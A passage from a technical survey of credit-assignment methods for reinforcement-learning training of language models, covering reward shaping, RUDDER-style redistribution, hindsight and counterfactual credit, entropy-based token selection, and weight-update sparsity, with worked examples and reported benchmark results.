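| R1-distilled Llama, 3B | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 42.9 | 45.1 |

The comparison is also uneven because GRPO-λ limits negative credit to −0.1 and the GRPO baseline doesn't, so failures count far less with GRPO-λ. Training capped responses at 256 tokens, or 768 for the largest model, which is very short for competition mathematics. The gain also depends on the training data. When the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K, plain GRPO scored 40.5% and beat all eight versions of GRPO-λ.

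A trace can only spread the information in the TD errors, so if every error is the same number, it has no information about individual tokens to spread. Even with a good critic, TD(λ) uses time as its only measure of relevance, as Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) object in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*. Recency is a poor guide when the mistake is in the second line of a 500-line solution, though it is reasonable for a robot that has just bumped into a wall.

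### Potential-based shaping

Another older method is to add intermediate rewards. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when such rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. They cite an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it was rewarded for moving toward its goal and not penalized for moving away.

Their theorem concerns extra rewards of the form

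F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the *potential* Φ is any function of the state. Adding such a reward never changes which policies are optimal. For any extra reward that can't be written this way, there is some environment in which adding it leads to the wrong policy.

With γ = 1, the extra rewards in an episode of T steps telescope:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

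If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). This sum is the same for every attempt at the task, so an agent gains nothing by riding in a circle.

The same cancellation limits what shaping can do for a language model. From step t onward, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(sₜ), which doesn't depend on the action. If a step's credit includes all later rewards, the potential therefore acts only as a baseline. Shaping does more only when the credit leaves out or shrinks later rewards, as GAE does when λ is below 1, and then errors in the potential cause bias.

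Several of the step rewards from earlier sections look like shaping, but not all of them qualify:

| Extra reward | Potential-based? |
|---|---|
| Change in a fixed critic's prediction | Yes, if the potential after the last step is 0 |
| 0.5 for finding the right page | Only if the episode gives the 0.5 back at the end |
| IGPO's information gain | Not as IGPO uses it, because the total still contains the answer's final log-probability |
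| A point for each correct step | No |
| A score for how promising the situation is | No |

Normalizing step rewards within a group, as MT-GRPO and IGPO do, also breaks the cancellation, because the subtracted averages depend on how many steps the episode has.

Setlur and colleagues base their progress rewards on a fixed prover's advantages. In a deterministic environment, these add up to the final reward minus the prover's starting value, so adding all of them to an episode's reward would only rescale the objective. But they credit each action with its own prover advantage and leave out the later ones. This deliberately changes the update, so the theorem doesn't guarantee where training will end up.

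### RUDDER moves the reward

Shaping leaves the original reward at the end of the episode, so the delay remains. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, take the final reward away and redistribute it. On average, a step should receive the change in expected return:

E[rₜ] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The subtracted term is 0 at the first step. In the running example, episode A's reward of 1 becomes 2/3 for the good search, 0 for the redundant one and 1/3 for the right answer. Episode C gets 2/3 for the search and −2/3 for the misreading, which sum to 0. After a good search, the later rewards average zero, so the trainer can judge each action by its immediate reward. Subtracting the starting value of 1/2 from the first reward gives the true advantages.

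RUDDER uses an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory, to read completed episodes and predict the final return at every step. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction. A correction at the end makes these rewards add up to the actual return, so the optimal policies stay the same even if the predictions are poor.

That guarantee applies to the total. If a trainer uses only the immediate rewards, prediction errors bias the credit, as they do with a critic at λ = 0.

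On three small artificial tasks, RUDDER's lead over TD methods grew exponentially with the reward delay. On 52 Atari games, it learned faster than PPO in 32 and slower in 20, and its final scores were higher in 29. The clearest gains were in games with long delays. In Bowling, where the points arrive at the end, RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball.

RUDDER's exponential speed-up over TD is unlikely to carry over to language models. TD methods start with uninformed value estimates and pass a delayed reward back step by step, but GRPO gives the final reward to every token at once, and its problem is noise. RUDDER also beat plain averaging of returns on a task with a lot of irrelevant later reward, and that advantage matters more for language models.

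RUDDER's predictor has already carried over to language models as the pretrained critic. In VC-PPO, for example, the critic learns from final rewards before policy training begins, and it predicts the same quantity as RUDDER's LSTM. Using this critic with λ = 0 gives nearly the same credit as RUDDER.

### SPA-RL and the limits of matching totals

Later methods often skip the predictions and fit step rewards directly to the episode totals. Jia and colleagues' error bound is based on this approach. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several methods that do this by least squares, and one that spreads the return evenly over all steps.

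*SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) applies the least-squares approach to language-model agents. A progress estimator gives each step a contribution ĉₜ, and training minimizes

(R − Σₜ ĉₜ)²

PPO then uses the contributions as step rewards, plus a bonus for actions the environment could execute. *SPA-RL* reports success rates 2.5% higher on average than the best earlier method's on WebShop, ALFWorld and VirtualHome, a simulation of household tasks. The bonus isn't potential-based, so a developer should check whether the agent starts to add harmless executable steps.

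Matching totals also leaves part of the credit undetermined. In the running example, A and B together show that the redundant search contributes 0. But the good search could get 1, the right answer 0 and the misreading −1, or the good search could get 0, the right answer 1 and the misreading 0. Both divisions fit all four episodes exactly. More episodes of the same kind wouldn't settle which is right, because every good search comes before exactly one answer. The division the estimator produces depends on its architecture and on what it learned from other tasks.

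### RREDCoT: redistribution over segments of reasoning

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to long chains of thought. It replaces RUDDER's LSTM with the policy's own probabilities, so it needs neither a second model nor new continuations.

The method scores segments of the reasoning because scoring every token would take thousands of evaluations. It first splits the text at simple markers such as line breaks, then repeatedly merges the two neighboring segments with the lowest combined entropy until a set number remains, and finally evens out the entropy across segments. It uses both markers and entropy because keywords alone would impose a human idea of where a thought ends, and entropy alone can place a cut where the model is only unsure between two synonyms that lead to the same continuation.

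At each boundary, the method feeds the reasoning so far back into the model and measures the probability of the reference answer y* and of a reference solution u*. A segment's raw score is

σₜ = [p(y* | after) − p(y* | before)] + [p(u* | after) − p(u* | before)]

The first difference measures whether the model could answer better if it stopped thinking there. IGPO uses a similar measure for whole turns. The second difference is a proxy for the value of continuing. Whole solutions have tiny probabilities (less than one in a billion for 200 tokens at 0.9 each), so it is more practical to compare log-probabilities. The method then normalizes the scores and multiplies the episode's credit by them.

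The normalization needs care in failed episodes. Suppose a segment's score is exactly its change in value, and GRPO gives episode C a credit of −1:

| Action in C | Change in value | Credit, dividing by the sum | Credit, dividing by the sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good search | +1/6 | +1/3 | −0.2 |
| Misreading and wrong answer | −2/3 | −4/3 | +0.8 |

Dividing the scores by their sum gives twice the true advantages. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values, as RREDCoT's main experiment did, would reward the misreading if the episode's credit is negative. The normalized scores also wouldn't sum to 1 when some scores are negative, so the return wouldn't be preserved. Anyone who combines absolute-value normalization with GRPO's credit should first check the signs in failed episodes.

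The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. The last column averages scores on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 and two other mathematics tests.

| Training method | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2026 (%) | Average of five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 | 61.5 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 72.2 |
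| RREDCoT | 90.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 74.5 |

RREDCoT led on four of the five tests, but it used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO, which might have closed a gap of 2.3 points with the same budget. The two methods also used different learning rates, although each rate suited its method, since GRPO did worse at RREDCoT's lower rate.

A smaller experiment scored segments by how much more likely they made the model's own answer, instead of the reference answer, and used a softmax to turn the scores into positive weights. This combination is sensible because, in a failed episode, the segments that made the wrong answer more likely get the most blame. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than comparable GRPO-trained models on three tests and worse on two.

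Ielanskyi and colleagues sampled 20 continuations from up to 40 points in solutions to 500 MATH problems, as VinePPO would, and compared several scoring methods with the resulting values. RREDCoT's scores correlated fairly well with the sampled values, especially late in a solution, and took 0.3 GPU-hours to compute, compared with about 80 for the sampling. Scores based on how much a segment influences the later text agreed closely with gradient sizes but measured something different from the sampled values, since a segment can strongly influence the later text without making a correct answer more likely.

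They also found that cutting off the sampled continuations early discards many that would have ended correctly. A trainer that saves compute this way would underestimate the value of prefixes that need long continuations.

RREDCoT has trouble when a problem has several quite different solutions. A segment that starts a valid alternative can lower the probability of the reference solution and lose credit as a result. Ielanskyi and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in mathematics, where they assume solutions are mostly unique up to rewriting. That assumption seems optimistic for geometry or programming.

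### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome and ask how much more likely it makes the action look. Write h(a | s, outcome) for the probability that the policy took action a in state s, given the outcome that followed. By Bayes' rule,

h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

An action that made no difference has a ratio of 1. When the only reward comes at the end, the advantage is

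A(s, a) = E[ (h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) − 1) · R ]

where the average runs over everything the policy might do from s.

In the running example, the policy searches well three times in four, but every successful episode begins with a good search. The ratio for a good search given success is therefore 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3, and its advantage is (4/3 − 1) × 1/2 = +1/6. The ratio for a bad search is 0, so its advantage is (0 − 1) × 1/2 = −1/2. Both advantages are correct. A successful episode contains information about bad searches even though the agent didn't make one. Ordinary policy gradients don't use that information directly.

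Finding h is the difficult part. Harutyunyan and colleagues train a separate model to predict the action from the state and the outcome. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the method had worked only on very simple tasks with a small table of states. Predicting a 300-token response is also much harder than predicting which of four moves an agent made.

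### HCAPO: asking the policy in hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate h without training a model for it. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the policy's prompt and measures how probable the original action is under that prompt. It averages the log-probability over the action's tokens, so long actions aren't penalized for their length. It then divides the result by its average over all actions in the episode and clips the ratio. HCAPO multiplies the discounted final reward by this ratio, normalizes the product, and adds it to the GRPO credit. In successful episodes, it sets the normalized product to zero when it is negative.

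With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HCAPO had a higher success rate than GRPO on both WebShop (73.8% vs. 66.1%) and ALFWorld (91.4% vs. 77.6%). Spreading credit over neighboring steps raised the ALFWorld success rate to 96.9%.

However, HCAPO's denominator isn't the one in the theory. The theory compares an action's probability with and without the outcome, while HCAPO compares it with other actions in the same episode. This can reverse the ranking:

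| Action | Probability without outcome | Probability with outcome | True ratio | HCAPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| Unusual but decisive query | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.59 |

The routine step gets more credit only because it was predictable. Tan and colleagues justify the average with the law of total probability, but that law applies to averaging one action over many outcomes, and they average many actions over one outcome. *RELACE* (2026) makes the right comparison by scoring the same action with and without the outcome in the context, which requires another evaluation.

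HCAPO also can't help much with failed episodes. Their reward is 0, so multiplying it by the hindsight ratio always gives 0, and the hindsight term is the same for C's good search as for the misreading, however likely each looks. RELACE applies its comparison to failed episodes too.

Both methods assume that a model that is told the outcome will assign the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires, but nothing in training ensures this. The prompt may shift the model toward actions that sound purposeful, or toward copying words from the final state. *GraphHCA* (2026) also identifies estimating h as the practical difficulty, and proposes replacing HCAPO's extra pass through the model with a closed-form estimate.

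### Counterfactual credit and Shapley values

Counterfactual methods come mostly from teams of agents that share one reward. A *difference reward* gives agent i the team's reward minus the reward the team would have earned without it, or with some default action in its place:

Dᵢ = R(all) − R(all without i)

COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018), replaces the default with an average over everything the agent might have done. The other agents' actions, a₋ᵢ, stay fixed:

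Aᵢ = Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ_a′ πᵢ(a′) · Q(s, a′, a₋ᵢ)

With only one agent, the sum equals V(s), so COMA's credit is the ordinary advantage. COMA was practical in the video game StarCraft because each unit had a short list of actions and a critic could score them all. A language model has too many possible messages to score them all, so a language-model version has to sample alternatives.

*Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment* (2026), or C3, assigns credit to individual messages in teams of language models. It freezes the transcript before a message, samples alternative messages, replays the rest of the collaboration from each, and subtracts the average reward of the alternatives. This is RLOO applied to a single message. It works because text is easy to branch, but resampling makes its credit estimates noisy.

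Shapley values address a different problem, that of dividing a finished reward fairly. Suppose a task has two steps. Either step alone earns 0, and both together earn 1. To find a step's Shapley value, add the steps in every possible order and average what the step contributes when it arrives:

| Order | Step 1 adds | Step 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, then step 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 1 | 0 |
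| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The values add up to the reward of 1. Difference rewards would give each step 1, for a total of 2, because removing either step reduces the reward to 0.

The advantages are different again, because they depend on the policy. If the policy takes each step half the time, the chance of success is 1/4 at the start, 1/2 after step 1 and 1 after step 2, so the advantages are +1/4 and +1/2. If it takes step 2 nine times in ten and step 1 still half the time, they become +0.45 and +0.10. Step 1 should now be reinforced more because the policy is likely to follow it with step 2. The Shapley values remain at 1/2 each because they divide credit fairly between the steps, which isn't what the policy gradient needs.

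*SCAR* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward model's score among tokens or longer spans of a response. It reports faster learning and higher final rewards than standard training on human preferences. The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of spans, over a million for 20 spans, so *SCAR* approximates it. The reward model also has to score responses with spans missing, although it was trained on complete ones.

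For reasoning and agents, removing a step often makes no sense. If a trainer deletes the good search from episode B but keeps the answer, the answer is still right and the search seems worthless. If the trainer instead lets the policy continue without the search, it measures the value of a different prefix, which is resampling.

### A written counterfactual is not a rerun

Without rerunning an episode, a language model has to guess what would have happened after a different action. A judge could read episode D and report that a better query would have found the right bridge, but it would be guessing what the search engine returns for that query and how the policy would read the page. HCAPO's probabilities are also guesses, because they come from a prompt and not from repeated attempts. Zhang counts such ratios as proxies, like the scores of critics and judges.

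How much this matters depends on how practical a real rerun is. On mathematics problems, a trainer can test hindsight scores on a few hundred prefixes in an afternoon, as Ielanskyi and colleagues did for RREDCoT. When an agent's actions can't be undone, a hindsight score may be the only estimate available. A developer can then build a copy of the environment that allows resets, measure how often the scores have the correct sign there, and use the result to decide how much weight to give them in the real task.

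## Which tokens the update changes

The policy gradient multiplies each token's credit by ∇ log π, and the size of that gradient depends on how concentrated the policy's probabilities were when it sampled the token. The update can therefore change the probabilities of two tokens with the same credit by very different amounts.

### Equal credit, unequal change

At each position, a language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. If the policy samples token a, the gradient of its log-probability is 1 − pₐ with respect to its own logit and −pⱼ with respect to the logit of any other token j. The squared length of this gradient is

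(1 − pₐ)² + Σⱼ≠ₐ pⱼ² = 1 − 2pₐ + Σⱼ pⱼ²

The policy samples token a with probability pₐ, so the average of 2pₐ is 2Σⱼ pⱼ², and the expected squared gradient is

1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

This average is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens and about 0.02 for a 99-to-1 choice. In the 99-to-1 choice, the values for the two tokens are very different. The table shows what happens if each sampled token gets a credit of +1 and the trainer takes a step of size 0.1 on the logits.

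| Sampled token | Squared gradient | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either token in an even choice | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| Likely token in a 99-to-1 choice | 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.99002 |
| Unlikely token in a 99-to-1 choice | 1.96 | 0.01 | 0.0122 |

Reinforcing a token that already had a probability close to 1 barely changes the policy. The unlikely token has the largest gradient in the table. Only one sample in a hundred picks it, but that sample supplies 99% of the average gradient for that choice.

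These figures are for the logits. The effect on the parameters also depends on the rest of the network, because all positions share the same parameters. But even when GRPO gives every token the same credit, its update falls mostly on uncertain positions and low-probability tokens.

### Token entropy and forking tokens

The usual measure of uncertainty at a position is its *token entropy*:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

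Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. An even two-way choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.056. Entropy is calculated from the policy's distribution at a position, before it picks a token, so the same word can have high entropy in one sentence and low entropy in another. Since −log p is never less than 1 − p, entropy is never less than the expected squared gradient, 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ². A position with an entropy below 0.01 therefore has an expected squared gradient below 0.01.

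At many positions, the model is nearly certain of the next token. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University, measured the entropy of over a million tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers to the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions. Half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. The top fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is about that of a 60-to-40 choice between two tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues call this top fifth *forking tokens*, because several continuations are likely at each of them.

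Among frequent tokens, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which often begin a new piece of reasoning. The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas.

To test whether the forking tokens matter, the researchers varied the *temperature*, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even, and temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the most likely token. Lowering the temperature only at forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others. Raising it at the other tokens could make the model write nonsense, and raising it at forking tokens worked far better.

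Part of this result follows from the arithmetic of temperature. A temperature of 2 turns a 60-to-40 choice into 55 to 45, but it raises the unlikely token in a 99-to-1 choice from 1% to 9%, which causes errors in words and formulas the model would otherwise get right. A temperature of 0.5 has almost no effect on a 99-to-1 choice. The test is good evidence that the model needs variety at its uncertain positions, but weak evidence that any particular one affects the answer.

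### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO on about 17,000 mathematics questions. One run of each size used every token. The other used only the highest-entropy fifth of each batch, with the same credit as before, and ignored the rest. These are the accuracies over 16 attempts per question:

| Model | Tokens in the update | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
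|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Top fifth | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Top fifth | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Top fifth | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 |

Dropping the lowest-entropy 80% of tokens from the update made no real difference to the 8B model and helped the two larger ones. The 8B model did about as well with a tenth or half of the tokens as with a fifth, and the larger models did slightly worse with a tenth. The 32B model's gain also carried over to LiveCodeBench, a programming test, although the model had trained on mathematics. An 8B run that used only the lowest-entropy 80% of tokens did much worse than one that used them all.

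The researchers think that forking tokens help the policy explore. Average entropy stayed higher when they trained on a fifth of the tokens than when they used a tenth, half or all of them. But the models trained on forking tokens also wrote responses that were 37% longer at 8B, 61% longer at 14B and 24% longer at 32B. Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of exploration.

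The poor result from training on only the bottom 80% of tokens by entropy is also weaker evidence than it seems that forking tokens have a special role in reasoning. Low-entropy tokens have small gradients on average, so training on them alone would probably improve the model less even if forking tokens had no such role. Common optimizers such as Adam partly compensate for small gradients, so gradient size may not be the whole explanation.

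Training barely changed which token positions had the highest entropy. The researchers took responses from the trained 14B model and marked the highest-entropy fifth of positions, once using the trained model's entropy and once using the base model's. The two sets overlapped by more than 86%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Training also changed entropy most at positions where it was already high.

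Evidence from other model families is limited. Llama-3.1-8B initially got only about 1% of the training questions right and often repeated words, so the researchers first taught it to imitate 10,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. Training on forking tokens then scored higher than training on all tokens, but both runs scored so low on AIME that the researchers find the result less convincing. The test was also only partly independent, because the Llama model had just learned to write like a Qwen model.

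Guo and colleagues' experiment with RhoMath 1.1B, which is not a Qwen model, offers some support. GRPO did better when it updated only tokens with a probability below 0.9. That rule uses the probability of the sampled token instead of the entropy at its position, though the two often select the same positions.

### Uncertain tokens and planning tokens

The name "forking token" suggests that the token marks a decision about how to solve the problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, checked this by identifying planning tokens without using entropy. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted a token as planning if it was part of one of these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach".

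Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected different ways to word a sentence or carry out a calculation.

The true share is probably higher, because the phrase list is deliberately incomplete and misses plans expressed in unusual words. A token can also affect the answer without expressing a plan. In Guo and colleagues' maple tree example, the digit that made the solution go wrong was part of a calculation. The finding undermines the claim that forking tokens are mostly strategic choices, but many of them could still affect the answer.

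The same paper proposes HICRA (Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment), which gives planning tokens extra credit:

c = A + α · |A|

Here A is the episode's reward minus the group average, and α is 0.2. In the running example, a planning phrase gets a credit of +0.6 instead of +0.5 in a successful episode and −0.4 instead of −0.5 in a failed one. When half the episodes succeed, a planning phrase that has no effect on the outcome gets an average credit of +0.1, while ordinary tokens average 0. The policy therefore learns to use planning phrases more often whether or not they help.

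HICRA's average on six mathematics tests was 2.1 to 4.1 points higher than GRPO's for four versions of Qwen models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was only 0.5 points higher, and HICRA did worse on two of the six tests. Ordinary PPO, which gives planning no special credit, can produce a similar gain. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero averaged 42.0% with PPO, compared with 42.2% for HICRA and 38.5% for GRPO.

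Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that which tokens are useful can change during training. Models often first became more certain about calculations and other routine steps. Accuracy then rose along with the variety of planning phrases. The first phase was short or missing in stronger models. This could explain why the Qwen3 models performed no worse when training ignored their low-entropy tokens. A weaker model that still makes many routine errors might need to train on those tokens.

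Another way to find important tokens is to measure how much each one affects the final answer. Li, Kang and colleagues shift credit toward the most influential tokens while keeping the total credit the same. They measure influence either by changing tokens and observing the effect on the answer, or by estimating that effect from gradients in a single backward pass. The gradient method improved mathematics results about as much as the more accurate perturbation method and added almost no computation. However, influence isn't the same as advantage, as Ielanskyi and colleagues found for segments of reasoning.

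### Uncertain turns

An agent's turns also differ in how much they affect the reward. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) resampled the agent's action at 294 points in search tasks and let the agent continue from there. At over half of these points, a different action had almost no effect on the reward, while at about 10% the reward varied widely. Choosing search terms and pages usually mattered more than reading the results or writing the answer.

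Resampling every turn takes too much compute, so CARL uses *action entropy* instead. It estimates this by sampling several complete actions and averaging their negative log-probability per token. Entropy predicts impact moderately well. For a randomly chosen pair of one high-impact point and one low-impact point, the high-impact point has higher entropy about 71% of the time.

CARL samples a few full episodes, then repeatedly branches from the point with the fewest sampled actions relative to its entropy. As in VinePPO, an action's credit is the change in average reward. The update uses only points where CARL has sampled more than one action.

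For a 4-billion-parameter model allowed up to 32 actions, CARL updated 72% fewer actions per question than GRPO and raised the average score on seven question-answering datasets from 57.4 to 59.2. The score measures word overlap with the reference answer. CARL generated 23% more actions, however, so it saved work in the update and not in the sampling. A test with at most ten actions shows where the gain came from:

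| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0 |
| CARL | 58.4 |
| CARL, updating every action | 57.5 |
| CARL, branching at random | 56.2 |
| CARL, with each episode's reward as credit | 52.9 |

Ignoring turns without alternatives added only 0.9 points, while separate credit for each action added 5.5. With outcome-only credit, CARL's selection of uncertain turns did worse than plain GRPO. That version also counts an action several times if several branches share it, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Even so, choosing the right turns to update doesn't make up for assigning them poor credit.

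### Reasoning tokens and action tokens

Within a turn, an agent often writes a long chain of thought and then a short action. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that actions made up 3% to 15% of the tokens in four environments. Its method, ActFocus, shifts the update toward action tokens by multiplying the credit from PPO or GRPO by a weight α for reasoning tokens and by at least 1 for action tokens. If 4% of the tokens are actions and α is 0.1, the actions' share of the total weight rises from 4% to at least 29%.

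Action tokens get additional weight according to their *energy*, which a frozen copy of the starting model computes from its logits zⱼ:

E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The paper interprets high energy as uncertainty, but energy isn't a function of the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 and leaves the probabilities and the entropy unchanged. Energy can still be a useful signal, since the size of the logits may contain information that the probabilities don't.

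In a 3-billion-parameter model playing Sokoban, He, Zhu and colleagues found that the average energy of action tokens correlated at 0.54 with how much the reward varied between attempts at the same puzzle. The energy of reasoning tokens had almost no correlation with that variation. These correlations are across puzzles, so they don't establish that the action tokens in a given response deserve more credit than the reasoning tokens.

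The training results are stronger evidence. With PPO, ActFocus raised the final success rate of 3-billion-parameter models from 26.2% to 37.5% on Sokoban and from 22.7% to 36.7% on WebShop. A 0.5-billion-parameter model went from 16.2% to 81.4% on small Sudoku puzzles. ActFocus also prevented or reduced several late collapses under GRPO.

On WebShop, the success rate was 36.7% with energy weighting, 30.9% with entropy weighting and 29.7% with all action tokens treated alike, so entropy weighting added little. The strength of the energy weighting mattered a great deal. Success rose to 39.8% at one setting and fell to 25.4% when the researchers doubled that setting.

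Removing all credit from reasoning tokens eventually made the WebShop run collapse. The best reasoning weight α was 0.3 on WebShop and 0.1 on Sokoban. Some reasoning credit is necessary because the agent may make its decision before it writes the action. If the chain of thought ends with "so I should push left", the action token "left" is nearly certain and has a tiny gradient. The agent made the choice earlier, in text that ActFocus downweights. All these experiments used Qwen2.5 models of at most 3 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the same values of α would suit larger models that do more of their planning in the chain of thought.

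### Sparse changes in the parameters

A separate line of work finds that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's parameters unchanged. This sparsity is different from training only on the forking tokens. The gradient from a single token can reach parameters throughout the network, so training on a fifth of the tokens doesn't mean changing only a fifth of the parameters.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The larger changes were spread over nearly all layers. When the researchers repeated two training runs and froze the parameters that had not changed the first time, they got almost the same models.

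The paper attributes the sparsity mainly to training on text the policy already finds likely. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct responses left about 91% of its parameters unchanged, compared with only about 7% for preference training on unfamiliar text.

Much of this sparsity also depends on the number format used for the weights. Most of these models use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with only seven bits for the digits of a number. Near 0.02, neighboring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its rounded value changes. At a typical learning rate of 10⁻⁶, this takes around 60 full-sized steps in the same direction. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that each step on Qwen3-1.7B changed only 0.4% to 0.5% of the rounded weights that the model uses to generate responses.

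Many trainers keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes accumulate until they cross a rounding boundary. Without this copy, changes below the rounding threshold are lost instead of accumulating. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that even with the copy, over 99.4% of the bf16 weights stayed the same at each step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found a gap between the 32-bit and bf16 changes in all five training settings it tried on a 30-billion-parameter model. The share of weights that visibly changed was 2.4% in 16-bit FP16 and 0.07% in 8-bit FP8.

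A fixed tolerance such as 0.00001 adds another distortion, because a weight near 0.0005 can move by two bf16 steps and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that detects every change in the stored value. They found 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

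But precision doesn't explain which parameters change. Five runs that started from the same model but used different data and training methods changed more of the same parameters than chance would predict. In one attention matrix, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for random changes. Zhu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model's structure steers updates toward certain parameters and that rounding hides the small changes elsewhere. This may also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues could freeze the apparently unchanged parameters with so little effect.

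### What entropy can and cannot reveal about credit

Entropy limits how much a position can matter on average. If the policy gives a token a probability of 1, its advantage is 0 because there is no alternative to compare it with. At an entropy below 0.01, one token has a probability of at least 99.8%, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the advantages at that position can't exceed about 0.04.

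High entropy guarantees nothing, because all the likely tokens may lead to the same result. Suppose that each choice in the running example comes down to one token, and that the policy can word its good search in two equally likely ways that return the same page. Leaving out the redundant search gives:

| Choice | Probabilities | Entropy | Standard deviation of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the good search | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.69 | 0 |
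| Good or bad search | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Right answer or misreading | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With Wang, Yu and colleagues' entropy cutoff of 0.672, the update would include the wording and leave out both choices that affect the reward. Entropy also has no sign to separate the right answer from the misreading. Both come from the same position and have the same entropy, so only the credit can determine which one to reinforce.

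Entropy cutoffs can also discard rare mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a file it needs and otherwise always succeeds. The entropy at that choice is only 0.056, but the deletion has an advantage of −0.99. A cutoff would drop the deletion token when it is sampled, although that token has a large gradient and deserves nearly all the blame. Guo and colleagues' rule would keep it because its probability was below 0.9.

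Entropy is therefore more useful for choosing where to sample alternatives than for setting how much credit a token gets. Developers who restrict the update to uncertain positions should also include every sampled token that had a low probability, and compare the result with an ordinary run at a similar response length.

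## Checking whether the assigned credit is right

A higher score after training is weak evidence that a method assigned credit correctly. In Guo and colleagues' test on GSM8K, most of SPO-chain's lead over GRPO came from updating fewer tokens, not from estimating their credit well. A method could also assign credit almost perfectly and gain nothing because the learning rate was badly chosen. To check the credit itself, a developer has to change an action, let the policy continue, and measure how much the reward changes.

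### Testing a single action

1. Name the unit that received the credit, such as a token, a sentence, a tool call or a whole turn.
2. Name the alternative action to compare it with.
3. Restore the state just before the unit. For text, this is the prefix. For an agent, it also includes files, databases and browser sessions.
4. Run both branches with the same continuation policy and the same grader.
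5. Run identical branches more than once, to find out how much the result varies when nothing has changed.
6. Compare the measured effect with the credit the method assigned.

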